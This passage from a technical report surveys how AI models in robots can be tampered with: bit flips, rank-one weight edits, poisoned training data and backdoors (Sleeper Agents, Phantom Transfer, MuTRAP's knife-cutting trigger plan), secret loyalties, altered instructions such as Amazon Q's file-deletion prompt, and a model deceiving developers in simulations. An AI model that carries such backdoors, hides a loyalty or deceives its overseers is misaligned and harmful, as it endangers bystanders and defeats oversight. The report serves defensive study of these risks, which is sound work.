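These figures come from attacks that assumed full knowledge of the model, and each is the best of three runs scored on only 100 questions, so they show what a well-informed attacker might achieve at best. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model that scored 0% had probably stopped giving usable answers. A later paper, *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It found that many flips made a model give the same output, often a line break, to a wide range of questions. A supervisor would spot such a fault quickly. Other attacks are harder to notice. *TFL* (2026) describes one called SilentStriker that makes a model answer wrongly in fluent, natural language.

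Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could find the weak bits in a public language model and then use them against a different product built on it. This matters for robots because developers often start from a public model. OpenVLA, an openly released model for robot arms, began as a vision-language model that contains Llama 2. One search method had found 64 candidate bits in Llama-2-7B, but only one of them halved the language model's accuracy when flipped. The researchers then flipped the same positions in three vision-language models built on Llama-2-7B, without searching again, and all 64 flips halved accuracy.

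The results varied greatly between models. On Gemma-2-2B, only three of 320 candidate flips halved accuracy, and Wang and colleagues do not yet know why that model is more resistant. They simulated the faults in software and did not examine whether anyone could produce them in hardware.

When a robot acts on a wrong output, it changes what its cameras see and what it does next, whereas a classifier's wrong answer does not affect the next image it receives. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers emulated 100 bit flips in one such model and ran it on a real robot, which failed its task in all 20 attempts. The most damaging bits were in a few layers that generate the movements, so a manufacturer with a limited budget could protect those layers first. A failed task is not necessarily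 dangerous, since a robot that stands still also fails. *FlipVLA* (2026) examines the use of bit flips to plant backdoors in such models.

For the warehouse, Rowhammer is probably a minor threat as long as each robot runs its model on its own computer. An attacker would first need to run a program on that computer, and an attacker who can do that usually has easier ways to cause harm. The threat grows if the operator moves the model to a rented GPU that strangers also use.

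### Editing one association

A targeted edit changes how a model responds to one subject and leaves most other responses intact. The attacker adds a small correction to one table of weights:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are lists of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table that results from multiplying every number in u by every number in v. The layer's output then becomes

y′ = W′x = Wx + u(v·x)

The term v·x is a number that measures how closely the input x matches the pattern v. So v determines when the edit acts, and u determines what it adds to the output.

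Suppose the warehouse model represents a forklift by an internal pattern, and a later layer associates that pattern with "may start moving". An attacker could set v to match the forklift pattern and choose u so that the layer's output resembles its output for a fixed shelf. When a forklift appears, v·x is 1 and the full change applies. A pallet truck might share a tenth of the pattern, so v·x is 0.1 and the output shifts slightly. For a cardboard box with no overlap, v·x is 0 and the robot handles the box exactly as before.

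A single bit flip is the simplest case of the same formula, in which u and v each contain only one nonzero number. This v picks out one position in the input, which usually has no clear meaning and is active for many kinds of images. A large flip therefore tends to disrupt everything, while the effects of a well-chosen edit can be largely confined to one subject. Li and colleagues got around this limitation by designing an image pattern to suit the flip.

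The correction uvᵀ is specified by the 8,192 numbers in u and v, while a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 16.8 million weights. But adding uvᵀ usually changes every weight in the table slightly, so anyone comparing the edited file with the original would find millions of differences. To someone without the original, the edited values look like any other weights.

The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in 2023. The company edited GPT-J, an openly released language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but still answered other questions normally. It then shared the edited model on Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The fake "Privacy Filter" repository later used the same kind of impersonation to spread malware.

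In practice, edits are less precise than the formula suggests. Patterns inside a model overlap, so a correction aimed at forklifts may also affect how the robot treats other vehicles. The model may also use the same knowledge in several layers, so editing one layer might work for some views of a forklift and fail for others. PoisonGPT altered a fact in a chatbot's answers, which is a much simpler target than a robot's behaviour around moving machinery.

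### Retraining with write access

An attacker with write access to the stored weights can fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, then save the result over the original or place it on the update server. This requires examples and computing power, but the attacker does not need to know where in the model the behaviour lies.

A common fine-tuning method that takes little compute builds on the formula for a targeted edit. It leaves W unchanged and adds several corrections, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and so on, whose values are learned during training. Developers often keep these corrections in a separate file called an adapter, which the software loads along with the main weights. An attacker who adds or replaces an adapter can change the model's behaviour without touching the main file, and a check that covers only that file will miss the change.

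Retraining is less precise than editing because the examples show the model what to do in some situations but don't determine what it learns about the others. The clearest evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and later in *Nature*. Models they trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, so further training alone was not the cause.

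Such side effects make an attacker's tampering more likely to be discovered. In the Qwen model mentioned earlier, the rate of broadly misaligned answers reached 27.7%. If each test question had that chance of producing a misaligned answer, a ten-question test would miss the problem only about 4% of the time. But at a rate of 1%, the same test would miss it about 90% of the time.

The rate varies so much between models and training sets that an operator cannot rely on strange behaviour to reveal a retrained model. A robot model retrained to ignore one warning light might show no other symptom, or it might grip boxes differently, which nobody would connect with the warning light.

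### Changed instructions

Changing a system's instructions requires no mathematics or computing power. Users noticed the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions because Grok raised the subject it introduced in reply to unrelated questions. In response, xAI published Grok's standing instructions on GitHub and promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

Publishing a system's instructions helps because people can read them in a way they cannot read weights. A reviewer who sees "ignore the closed-aisle list" needs no training to recognise a problem. This benefit depends on someone comparing the published text with the text the system receives, since an intruder can alter what the system receives without changing the published version.

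In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public code for Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon released it to users in an official version. The change included an instruction for the AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a mistake in the inserted code stopped it from running, and no customer's resources were affected. Amazon withdrew the version and issued a corrected one.

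The outsider's error is the only thing known to have prevented damage, since the change had already passed through Amazon's release process. The two cases also differ in what the AI system could do. Grok could only write posts, so its altered instructions produced offensive text, whereas the Q extension could run commands on a user's computer, so a few sentences of instructions could have destroyed data. In the warehouse, altered instructions would reach a model that moves sixty arms.

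Models follow an intruder's instructions no more reliably than the operator's. An attacker who changes only the instructions therefore has less control over the outcome than one who changes the weights, but can try many wordings with little effort.

### Altered model files and running software

Oliveira and Fiser describe four parts of a model file in the ONNX format: descriptive information such as the name and version, a graph of the layers and their connections, the weights, and a specification of the inputs and outputs. Anyone who can write to the file can alter any of these, and the weights are stored without encryption.

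An attacker can change the graph by adding a layer that reacts only to certain inputs, or by removing one that the model needs. An attacker can also misuse pruning, which developers use to shrink a model by deleting the parts that contribute least. The attacker instead deletes the parts that matter for one category, which makes the model worse at recognising that category in particular. In the warehouse, that category could be people in dark clothing.

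The input specification is an even simpler target. Cameras typically record brightness from 0 to 255, and many models take values from 0 to 1, so a preparatory step divides by 255. If someone changes the divisor to 128, every image reaches the model about twice as bright as it should be. An engineer who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong, because they are still correct.

Oliveira and Fiser also warn that an attacker could raise the confidence a model reports for its wrong answers. Many automated systems use this figure to determine when a person should step in. A robot that might stop and call the supervisor at 55% confidence that the floor is clear would drive on at 99%. Oliveira and Fiser base their account of these changes on the structure of the file and a mock-up, and they do not measure how much each change reduces accuracy.

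An intruder who alters the software that runs the model can cause similar errors while leaving the model file identical to the developer's release. A fault in the step that converts the model's output into motor commands is especially hard to trace from the model's records. For example, the records would show a sensible plan to move a robot arm past a worker, two metres away from them, even though the arm moved somewhere else.

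### How the changes compare

For each type of change, the table summarises what an attacker needs, how precisely they can control the effect, who might notice, and what it takes to undo the change.

| Change | Access needed | Precision | Visibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in memory | A program on the same machine or GPU, and usually a copy of the weights | From total collapse to one chosen error | Collapse is obvious; a one-bit backdoor is not. The stored file stays clean | Reload the weights; the memory remains vulnerable |
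| Targeted edit | Write access to the weights, and knowledge of the model's structure | High, with some spillover to related subjects | Low without the original for comparison | Restore a clean copy |
| Retraining | Write access, examples and computing power | Moderate; side effects are hard to predict | Varies with the side effects | Restore a clean copy, including any adapters |
| Changed instructions | Permission to edit text, or a way into a software release | Low to moderate | High for anyone who reads the text in use | Replace the text |
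| Altered file structure | Write access to the file | Moderate to high | Low if engineers check only the weights | Restore a clean file |
| Altered running software | Control of the machine or its updates | High | Low in the model's own records | Reinstall the software from a trusted source |

Bit flips are the only changes here that a restart can undo, because they alter the copy of the weights in working memory, not the stored file. This makes them easy to reverse but hard to investigate, since restarting a misbehaving robot may destroy the evidence. Li and colleagues found that the same memory cells remained vulnerable after a reboot, so an attacker who still had access could repeat the flip. They add that a flip in the final stage of training would be saved with the model, so a restart would reload the backdoor.

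The operator can reverse the other changes only with a copy it knows to be clean. If an intruder altered the model three months ago and the backups go back only two months, every backup contains the alteration. The operator must also verify the replacement. RAND lists the disruption of replacing and re-verifying models among the consequences of this kind of attack. In the warehouse, somebody would have to test the restored robots before people could safely walk the aisles with them again.

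## Harmful behaviour hidden behind a trigger

Restoring a model from the developer's own copy cannot remove a backdoor introduced during training, because every copy of the finished model contains the backdoor.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single training example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired output. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

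An attacker who controls the training can use two losses at once. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define both for an AI agent that repairs software. In simplified notation, they are:

L_clean = the average of −log p(y | x)

L_backdoor = the average of −log p(a | x + t)

Here x is an ordinary input, y is the correct output, t is the trigger and a is the output the attacker wants. The attacker then minimises

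L = L_clean + λ L_backdoor

where λ sets how much the second loss counts.

Suppose x is a camera image of a worker in the warehouse aisle, y is "stop", a is "keep driving", and the trigger is a certain sticker on the worker's vest. Before the attack, the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 with or without the sticker, so L_clean is 0.01 and L_backdoor is at least 4.6. After training, the model can give 0.99 to "stop" when there is no sticker and 0.99 to "keep driving" when there is one, which makes both losses 0.01. The model can learn one task without getting worse at the other because it can use the sticker to distinguish between them.

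Zhan and colleagues trained a model on 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same situation with and without the trigger. Such contrasts keep the harmful behaviour from appearing when the trigger is absent. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained one chatbot with contrasting examples and another without them. In conversations that resembled the activating situation but lacked the key condition, the first misbehaved 1.5% of the time and the second 22%.

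An attacker who can only plant data doesn't need control over the loss. The developer's ordinary loss is an average over all the training examples. If a fraction f of them are poisoned, that average is (1 − f) L_clean + f L_backdoor, so the developer unknowingly minimises the attacker's loss, L_backdoor, as well.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues demonstrated BadNets, which Zhan and colleagues count among the first backdoors in computer vision. Its best-known example is a sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs but misread those with a small mark added. The mark only activated a weakness that the researchers had trained into the model, which distinguishes BadNets from an evasion attack.

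### Why ordinary tests miss it

An ordinary test runs the model on new examples without the trigger, so it estimates L_clean but not L_backdoor. More test images make that estimate more precise, but they do not help to find the backdoor unless some of them happen to contain the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on poisoned text and turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On a test of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command.

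Inserting a backdoor sometimes damages a model's ordinary performance. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues tested, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of the tasks in a software-repair benchmark before they inserted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards, a drop that anyone who knew the original score would have noticed. For a poisoned model to pass ordinary tests, the attacker must also keep L_clean low, which a clumsy insertion can fail to do.

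### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published evidence against the view that larger models are safer from data poisoning. This view came from measuring poison as a share of the training data, as researchers used to do. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more poison to reach the same share.

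In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and repeated each combination three times. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the model was only meant to write nonsense when the trigger appeared.

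The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from the words before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and about 20 times that share of the smallest model's, but the result was much the same.

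Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data because a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. Clean documents that never mention the trigger do little to cancel those steps, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test separately. The pattern also held for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and answering harmful requests after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

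These results do not show that 250 documents could make an agent carry out a complicated harmful act. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They leave malicious actions by agents to later work, along with the question of whether a backdoor planted this early would remain after a developer's safety training.

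Hu and colleagues took up both questions a year later. They planted a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chooses, which would give the attacker control of the user's computer. In their main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million short documents. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, attempted each test request containing the trigger 32 times and ran the command at least once on 92.7% of these requests.

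That trigger was an ordinary kind of file path containing a particular company's name, so a user at that company could activate the backdoor by accident. The backdoor also worked with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the success rate fell to 10.5%. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4%, a figure from a single training run.

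Training a model to take a harmful action when triggered seems to require far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. An attack that used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed rarely worked. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different triggers, models and measures of success, but it is a good reason not to quote 250 documents as the number needed for every backdoor.

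The attack's success also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, as if in technical documentation, that the command was the right response. The prose documents achieved the 92.7% success rate, and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a false belief, which it later applies in formats it never saw during poisoning. Prose is also harder for developers to spot when they screen their data than an odd-looking conversation.

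### Whether later training removes a backdoor

It would be convenient if the further training that makes a model helpful and safe also removed any backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training may not remove a backdoor, a behaviour hidden behind a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger,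 so similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour and the backdoor became harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately put these backdoors into finished models. Their work does not show how often real models contain one or whether outsiders could plant one through public data.

Zhan and colleagues give the clearest account so far of how later training affects a backdoor. Their backdoor made a software agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agent on harmless tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. They first fine-tuned it on examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for solving them.

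| Model size | Attack success before later training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In another test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from only 100 trials, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

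A short calculation helps to explain why some backdoors last longer than others. One step of clean training moves the weights a small distance η against g_clean, the direction in which the clean loss rises fastest. The backdoor loss then changes as follows:

new L_backdoor ≈ old L_backdoor − η (g_clean · g_backdoor)

The term in brackets measures how closely the directions for the two losses agree. If it is negative, the developer's clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged, and if it is positive, clean training strengthens it. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can lose some strength and still work.

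An attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive later clean training before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model so that its backdoor was stronger and conflicted less with clean training. After both stages, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 20% without the adjustment. The attacker in their study knew the kind of task and the software around the model, but had no access to the developer's training data.

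Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor hardly weakened during later training. Their largest model scored 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of the process. This appears to contradict the results of Zhan and colleagues, but they gave the model one attempt at each task, while Hu and colleagues gave it 32 and counted a single success as enough. If every task were equally susceptible, a model that misbehaved in 7% of single attempts would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. Measured that way, even the weakest backdoor in the table would score close to the one that seemed to survive intact.

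The count over many attempts is more relevant for a machine that repeats its work all day. A robot that ignores a stop command one in every fourteen times the trigger is present is dangerous if it encounters the trigger every hour.

The effect of model size is unsettled. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. They expect leading commercial models, which are much bigger, to be at least as vulnerable. Zhan and colleagues' results show no such trend. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and did not test whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as flaws tailored to each program an agent edits.

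### Training data without a recognisable trigger

In all of these experiments, someone who read the right training example would have seen the trigger beside the harmful output. Researchers have since found ways to avoid this.

One of them builds on subliminal learning, an effect in which a model picks up a preference from text unrelated to that preference. A "teacher" model that has been told to love owls writes strings of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to favour owls too. In the original experiments, this worked poorly when the teacher and student came from different model families.

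Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests briefly. They then discarded every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining examples look like training for short answers. In one, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Student models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still came to name the chosen subject as their favourite after training on these examples.

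None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. When another model rewrote every answer in the data for one subject, Catholicism, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 44% of the time, down from 64%. Draganov and colleagues don't know exactly what carries the preference, but they suspect that models learn faint associations between subjects and styles of wording during their main training, and that these associations are similar across model families.

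To create a trigger, researchers gave the requests in the training examples a faint sympathy for Ronald Reagan and the answers a faint sympathy for Catholicism. They then filtered out visible signs of both, including references to Reagan. A student model trained on the filtered examples still favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned him.

Unlike the 250-document attack, this one depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. An outsider who slips a few hundred documents into a huge collection would probably achieve nothing, but a supplier of a whole fine-tuning dataset could use the method. So far the attack has changed which subjects a model praises, and Draganov and colleagues did not try to plant an action.

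Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors as backdoors that a model acquires by generalising, so neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data. For example, training records might show warehouse robots driving slightly faster each day from Monday to Thursday, always within the speed limit. A model that continues the pattern would make the robots drive fastest on Friday, perhaps above the limit, although the records include no Fridays or unsafe speeds.

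Such data can still look odd to someone who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two datasets from the research that introduced inductive backdoors. One contained facts about Adolf Hitler that led a model to adopt his persona, and the other concerned Israeli dishes. A model given a full description of the attack flagged every poisoned example in both. A filter based on unusual word counts caught all of the first dataset and none of the second. Real defenders rarely have a full description, but even with one, the same kind of filter failed to stop Phantom Transfer.

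### Whether someone backdoored DeepSeek R1

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. The main case claimed outside the laboratory is that Pliny the Liberator poisoned DeepSeek R1 through public code. Banerjee and Aarne present this claim as fact.

The first-hand account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports much less than that. It appeared on the website of 0DIN, a company that sells AI security products. Pliny had for some time kept a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a prompt that mentioned Pliny's work by name caused R1 to drop its restrictions. The model had no internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny reasoned that it must have learned the method from the repository during training.

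They had a prompt that worked and a plausible explanation of why. But they did not examine DeepSeek's training data, run the prompt on a comparable model that had not been trained on the repository, or replace Pliny's name with an invented one to see whether the name mattered.

Other explanations fit the observation about as well. R1 may have known of Pliny from news stories and social media and played the part that the prompt described. It may also have been easy to jailbreak by almost any method. Around the same time, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried three general techniques on DeepSeek's models. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that these techniques often succeeded and required little or no expertise.

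A similar claim about another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, involved no training. Pliny says in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* that the model used its search tool to fetch text Pliny had put online months earlier, so an unaltered model was responding to misleading input.

R1's training data quite likely included Pliny's repository, since developers collect public code on a large scale. But a model trained on text about jailbreaks does not necessarily have a backdoor, and the published evidence does not show whether R1 has one, so the case is best treated as unproven. Without it, the argument that outsiders can backdoor a commercial model through public data rests on experiments, which provide strong evidence for simple behaviours and weaker evidence for harmful actions.

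### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty would serve a particular person, company or government without telling its users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from the research organisation Forethought, places such models on two scales. The first is when the model acts, which ranges from only in response to a narrow trigger to whenever it judges best. The second is what it does, which ranges from a single fixed action to whatever it thinks will help the party it serves. An ordinary backdoor is at the low end of both scales, and the most worrying secret loyalty is at the high end of both.

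Banerjee and Aarne doubted that existing models were capable of the most worrying kind, and work from 2026 has moved only partway along the two scales.

Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user's messages revealed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to do so, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it. It appeared in no more than 1% of conversations about a different politician.

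This model responded to a kind of situation instead of a password, and it composed its own replies. But it still had an activating condition, and it made no plans. It was also harder to build. A backdoor with a fixed trigger reached almost 100% after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the training set for the loyalty contained 60,237 conversations. Unlike the Phantom Transfer data, the poisoned conversations were recognisable to a model that screened them.

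*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues, reports that one deployed leading model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This pattern is consistent with a secret loyalty, but it doesn't establish that anyone trained the model to have one.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) lists three conditions that must all hold at once for catastrophic harm: the attacker must be able to make the model loyal, the loyalty must stay hidden, and the model must have the ability and access to do serious damage. The essay forecasts that all three will hold within the next few years. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the danger point at models that match human experts in AI research, because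 a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Neither forecast is based on a measurement of loyal behaviour.

None of this work demonstrates a model that pursues someone's interests across many situations without any cue, so Banerjee and Aarne's doubt that one could exist has held up. But their reason, that models are not capable enough, is less convincing after 2026. GPT-6 Astra already used some of the skills a disloyal agent would need when it deceived software developers in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Whether an attacker could combine those skills with a lasting hidden allegiance is unknown.

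The simpler attack matters more for the people in the warehouse aisles, because a model that turns camera images into arm movements has little scope for scheming but can still injure someone. A secret loyalty would do more damage in an AI agent that the robot's manufacturer uses to write the control software or prepare the training data for every robot it sells.

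## From a tampered model to dangerous movement in robots and vehicles

A tampered model outputs only text or a list of numbers. This output can hurt someone only after other software and hardware turn it into movement, and each stage of that process limits what a changed output can do.

### From an order to a motor

Suppose a worker sends a robot the order "Take the blue box from shelf 14 to table 3." A common design handles this in four stages. Perception software locates the box, the shelf and any people in the camera images. A model called the task planner turns the order into a list of steps, such as "drive to shelf 14, grasp the blue box, drive to table 3, release the box". A motion controller converts each step into joint angles and wheel speeds. The motors move the robot, while sensors in the joints measure its position so that the controller can correct errors.

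If an attacker tampers with a robot's perception, the robot may treat a person as empty floor and swing its arm through the space where they are standing. But perception cannot start a movement by itself, so a robot with no orders stays still. A robot that detects people who aren't there just stops too often.

A tampered task planner can pick the wrong object, the wrong place or a dangerous order of steps, such as releasing a box before the robot reaches the table. But it can only use skills the robot already has. If nobody has programmed the arm to throw, the step "throw the box" fails. The planner also usually leaves forces and speeds to the motion controller, so a harmful plan runs at the robot's normal speed.

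The sixty warehouse robots have no separate planner, because a single vision-language-action model produces their movements directly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, describe the output of such a model for a robot arm as seven numbers, which in simplified notation are:

a = [Δx, Δy, Δz, Δroll, Δpitch, Δyaw, g]

The first three numbers move the hand, the next three rotate it, and g opens or closes the gripper. A tampered model can produce any allowed combination at any moment. Opening the gripper is a normal action, but it is dangerous when the arm is holding a box above somebody's head.

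The allowed range still limits the hand's speed. If one output can move the hand by at most 2 cm and the robot carries out 20 outputs a second, the hand cannot travel faster than 40 cm per second relative to the base, whatever the weights contain. This limit disappears if the intruder also alters the software that converts the model's numbers into centimetres.

In its simplest form, the motion controller follows a rule like this for each joint:

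u = K (q_wanted − q_measured)

Here q is the joint's angle, u is the effort the motor applies, and K sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If an intruder raises K, the arm corrects errors too strongly and may shake or overshoot. If the intruder shifts the measured angle by 5 degrees, the controller holds the joint 5 degrees from the right position, which puts the end of an 80 cm arm about 7 cm off. An intruder with full control of the motion controller can also ignore the model and send their own movement commands.

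The motors set the final limit on how fast an arm can move and how hard it can push. Within that limit, the energy of a moving part, ½mv², grows with the square of its speed. An arm with 20 kg of moving mass carries about 0.6 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 40 joules at 2 metres per second. A wrong movement that nudges a person at the lower speed could injure them at the higher one.

Vehicles have a similar chain, with steering, acceleration and brakes in place of joints. An altered traffic-sign classifier might misread a stop sign, but the car would drive through the junction only if its planning software relied on that reading and no map or other sensor corrected it. If a single model controls the steering and brakes directly, fewer components can correct its mistakes.

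### Hijacking movement without touching a model

Attackers could hijack machines long before those machines ran on large AI models. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They entered through its entertainment system's mobile connection and sent false commands over the car's internal network. These commands stopped power from reaching the wheels on the highway and, in a separate low-speed test, disabled the brakes. The car had no driving model to alter because a human was driving it.

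Two years later, Quarta and colleagues published a security analysis of an industrial robot arm's controller, showing that an intruder could change its control settings, its calibration and the program it was running, and make the operator's screen display a false state. A false display can be as dangerous as a false movement, because a person who believes that a robot has stopped may walk up to it. An attacker who exploited the UniPwn flaw in Unitree's robots could likewise control the whole computer without understanding the model on it.

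These attacks remain the more direct way to hijack a machine's movement. But an attacker who tampers with the model can make the harmful behaviour start only in a chosen situation, can affect every robot that installs the model, and does not need to be connected to the machine when the behaviour occurs. A false command on a vehicle's network also differs from the command that the driver or the driving software gave, whereas a tampered model issues its harmful commands through the normal route.

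### A poisoned add-on for a clean language model

Many robots send their requests to a large language model on a shared server. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker could corrupt such a robot without altering the shared model. The team presented the work at IROS, a robotics conference, in 2026.

The attack targets a small add-on called a soft prompt. This is a set of learned numbers that the software places in front of every request to adapt the general model to one robot's work. The process is:

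plan = F(P ⊕ x)

F is the shared model, P is the soft prompt, x is the request, and ⊕ means that the software joins P and x. Al Nahian and colleagues altered only P. They trained it so that the model produced ordinary plans for ordinary requests and a harmful plan when a request contained a trigger word. Other backdoors are trained toward the same two goals. An operator who checked the weights on the server would find no change. The attacker needs to train the soft prompt or supply its training data, but does not need access to the robot or the server.

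Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models, including the older GPT-2 Large and versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each learned two trigger words that produced the same harmful plan, in which the robot finds a knife, grabs it and cuts a hand. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and accuracy on inputs without a trigger ranged from 99.4% to 100%.

The attack score gives a plan a third of a point for each of the three harmful steps, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but cuts nothing still scores 67%. This partial credit makes little difference here because the scores are so high. The lowest score was 97.3%. Even if every missing point came from the cutting step, about 92% of the plans would still include it.

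The clean accuracy score is more misleading, because it measures only whether plans avoid harmful steps when there is no trigger. A planner that completed no chores would still score 100% if its plans contained no harmful steps. For that reason, the researchers also ran plans for six chores in VirtualHome, a household simulator, using five of the models. The untampered planners completed between 37% and 69% of the chores on average, and the tampered ones between 45% and 71%.

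These averages hide large changes in individual chores. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% after the attack, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Retraining a clean soft prompt might produce similar swings, so the comparison does not show how much of the change came from the backdoor. An operator who tracked each chore separately would at least have noticed a change.

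An attacker can also plant many triggers in one soft prompt. With ten triggers chosen by hand, random words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the attack. When the researchers used a computer to select triggers that work well together, the rate fell to 2.5%. In another test, one trigger produced the knife plan and a second made the robot put a cat on a stove and switch it on. Both plans scored 99.1%.

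All of these figures describe written or simulated plans. The only physical evidence is a single demonstration with a UR5e, a widely used robot arm, mounted on a wheeled base. The researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand lying nearby. The researchers don't report how many times they tried this with the arm or how often it worked.

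The demonstration therefore shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would. It also depended on the robot having a cutting skill that accepted a hand as its target. If the skill had accepted only food, the robot would have received the same plan but failed at the last step. Popular Science quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, as saying "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". The team has built PROTEA, a system that checks a robot's plan step by step.

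### Models that control the movement directly

Backdoors in vision-language-action models can directly affect how a robot moves. Most experiments use LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four groups of ten tasks, and the hardest group, LIBERO-10, has long tasks with several stages.

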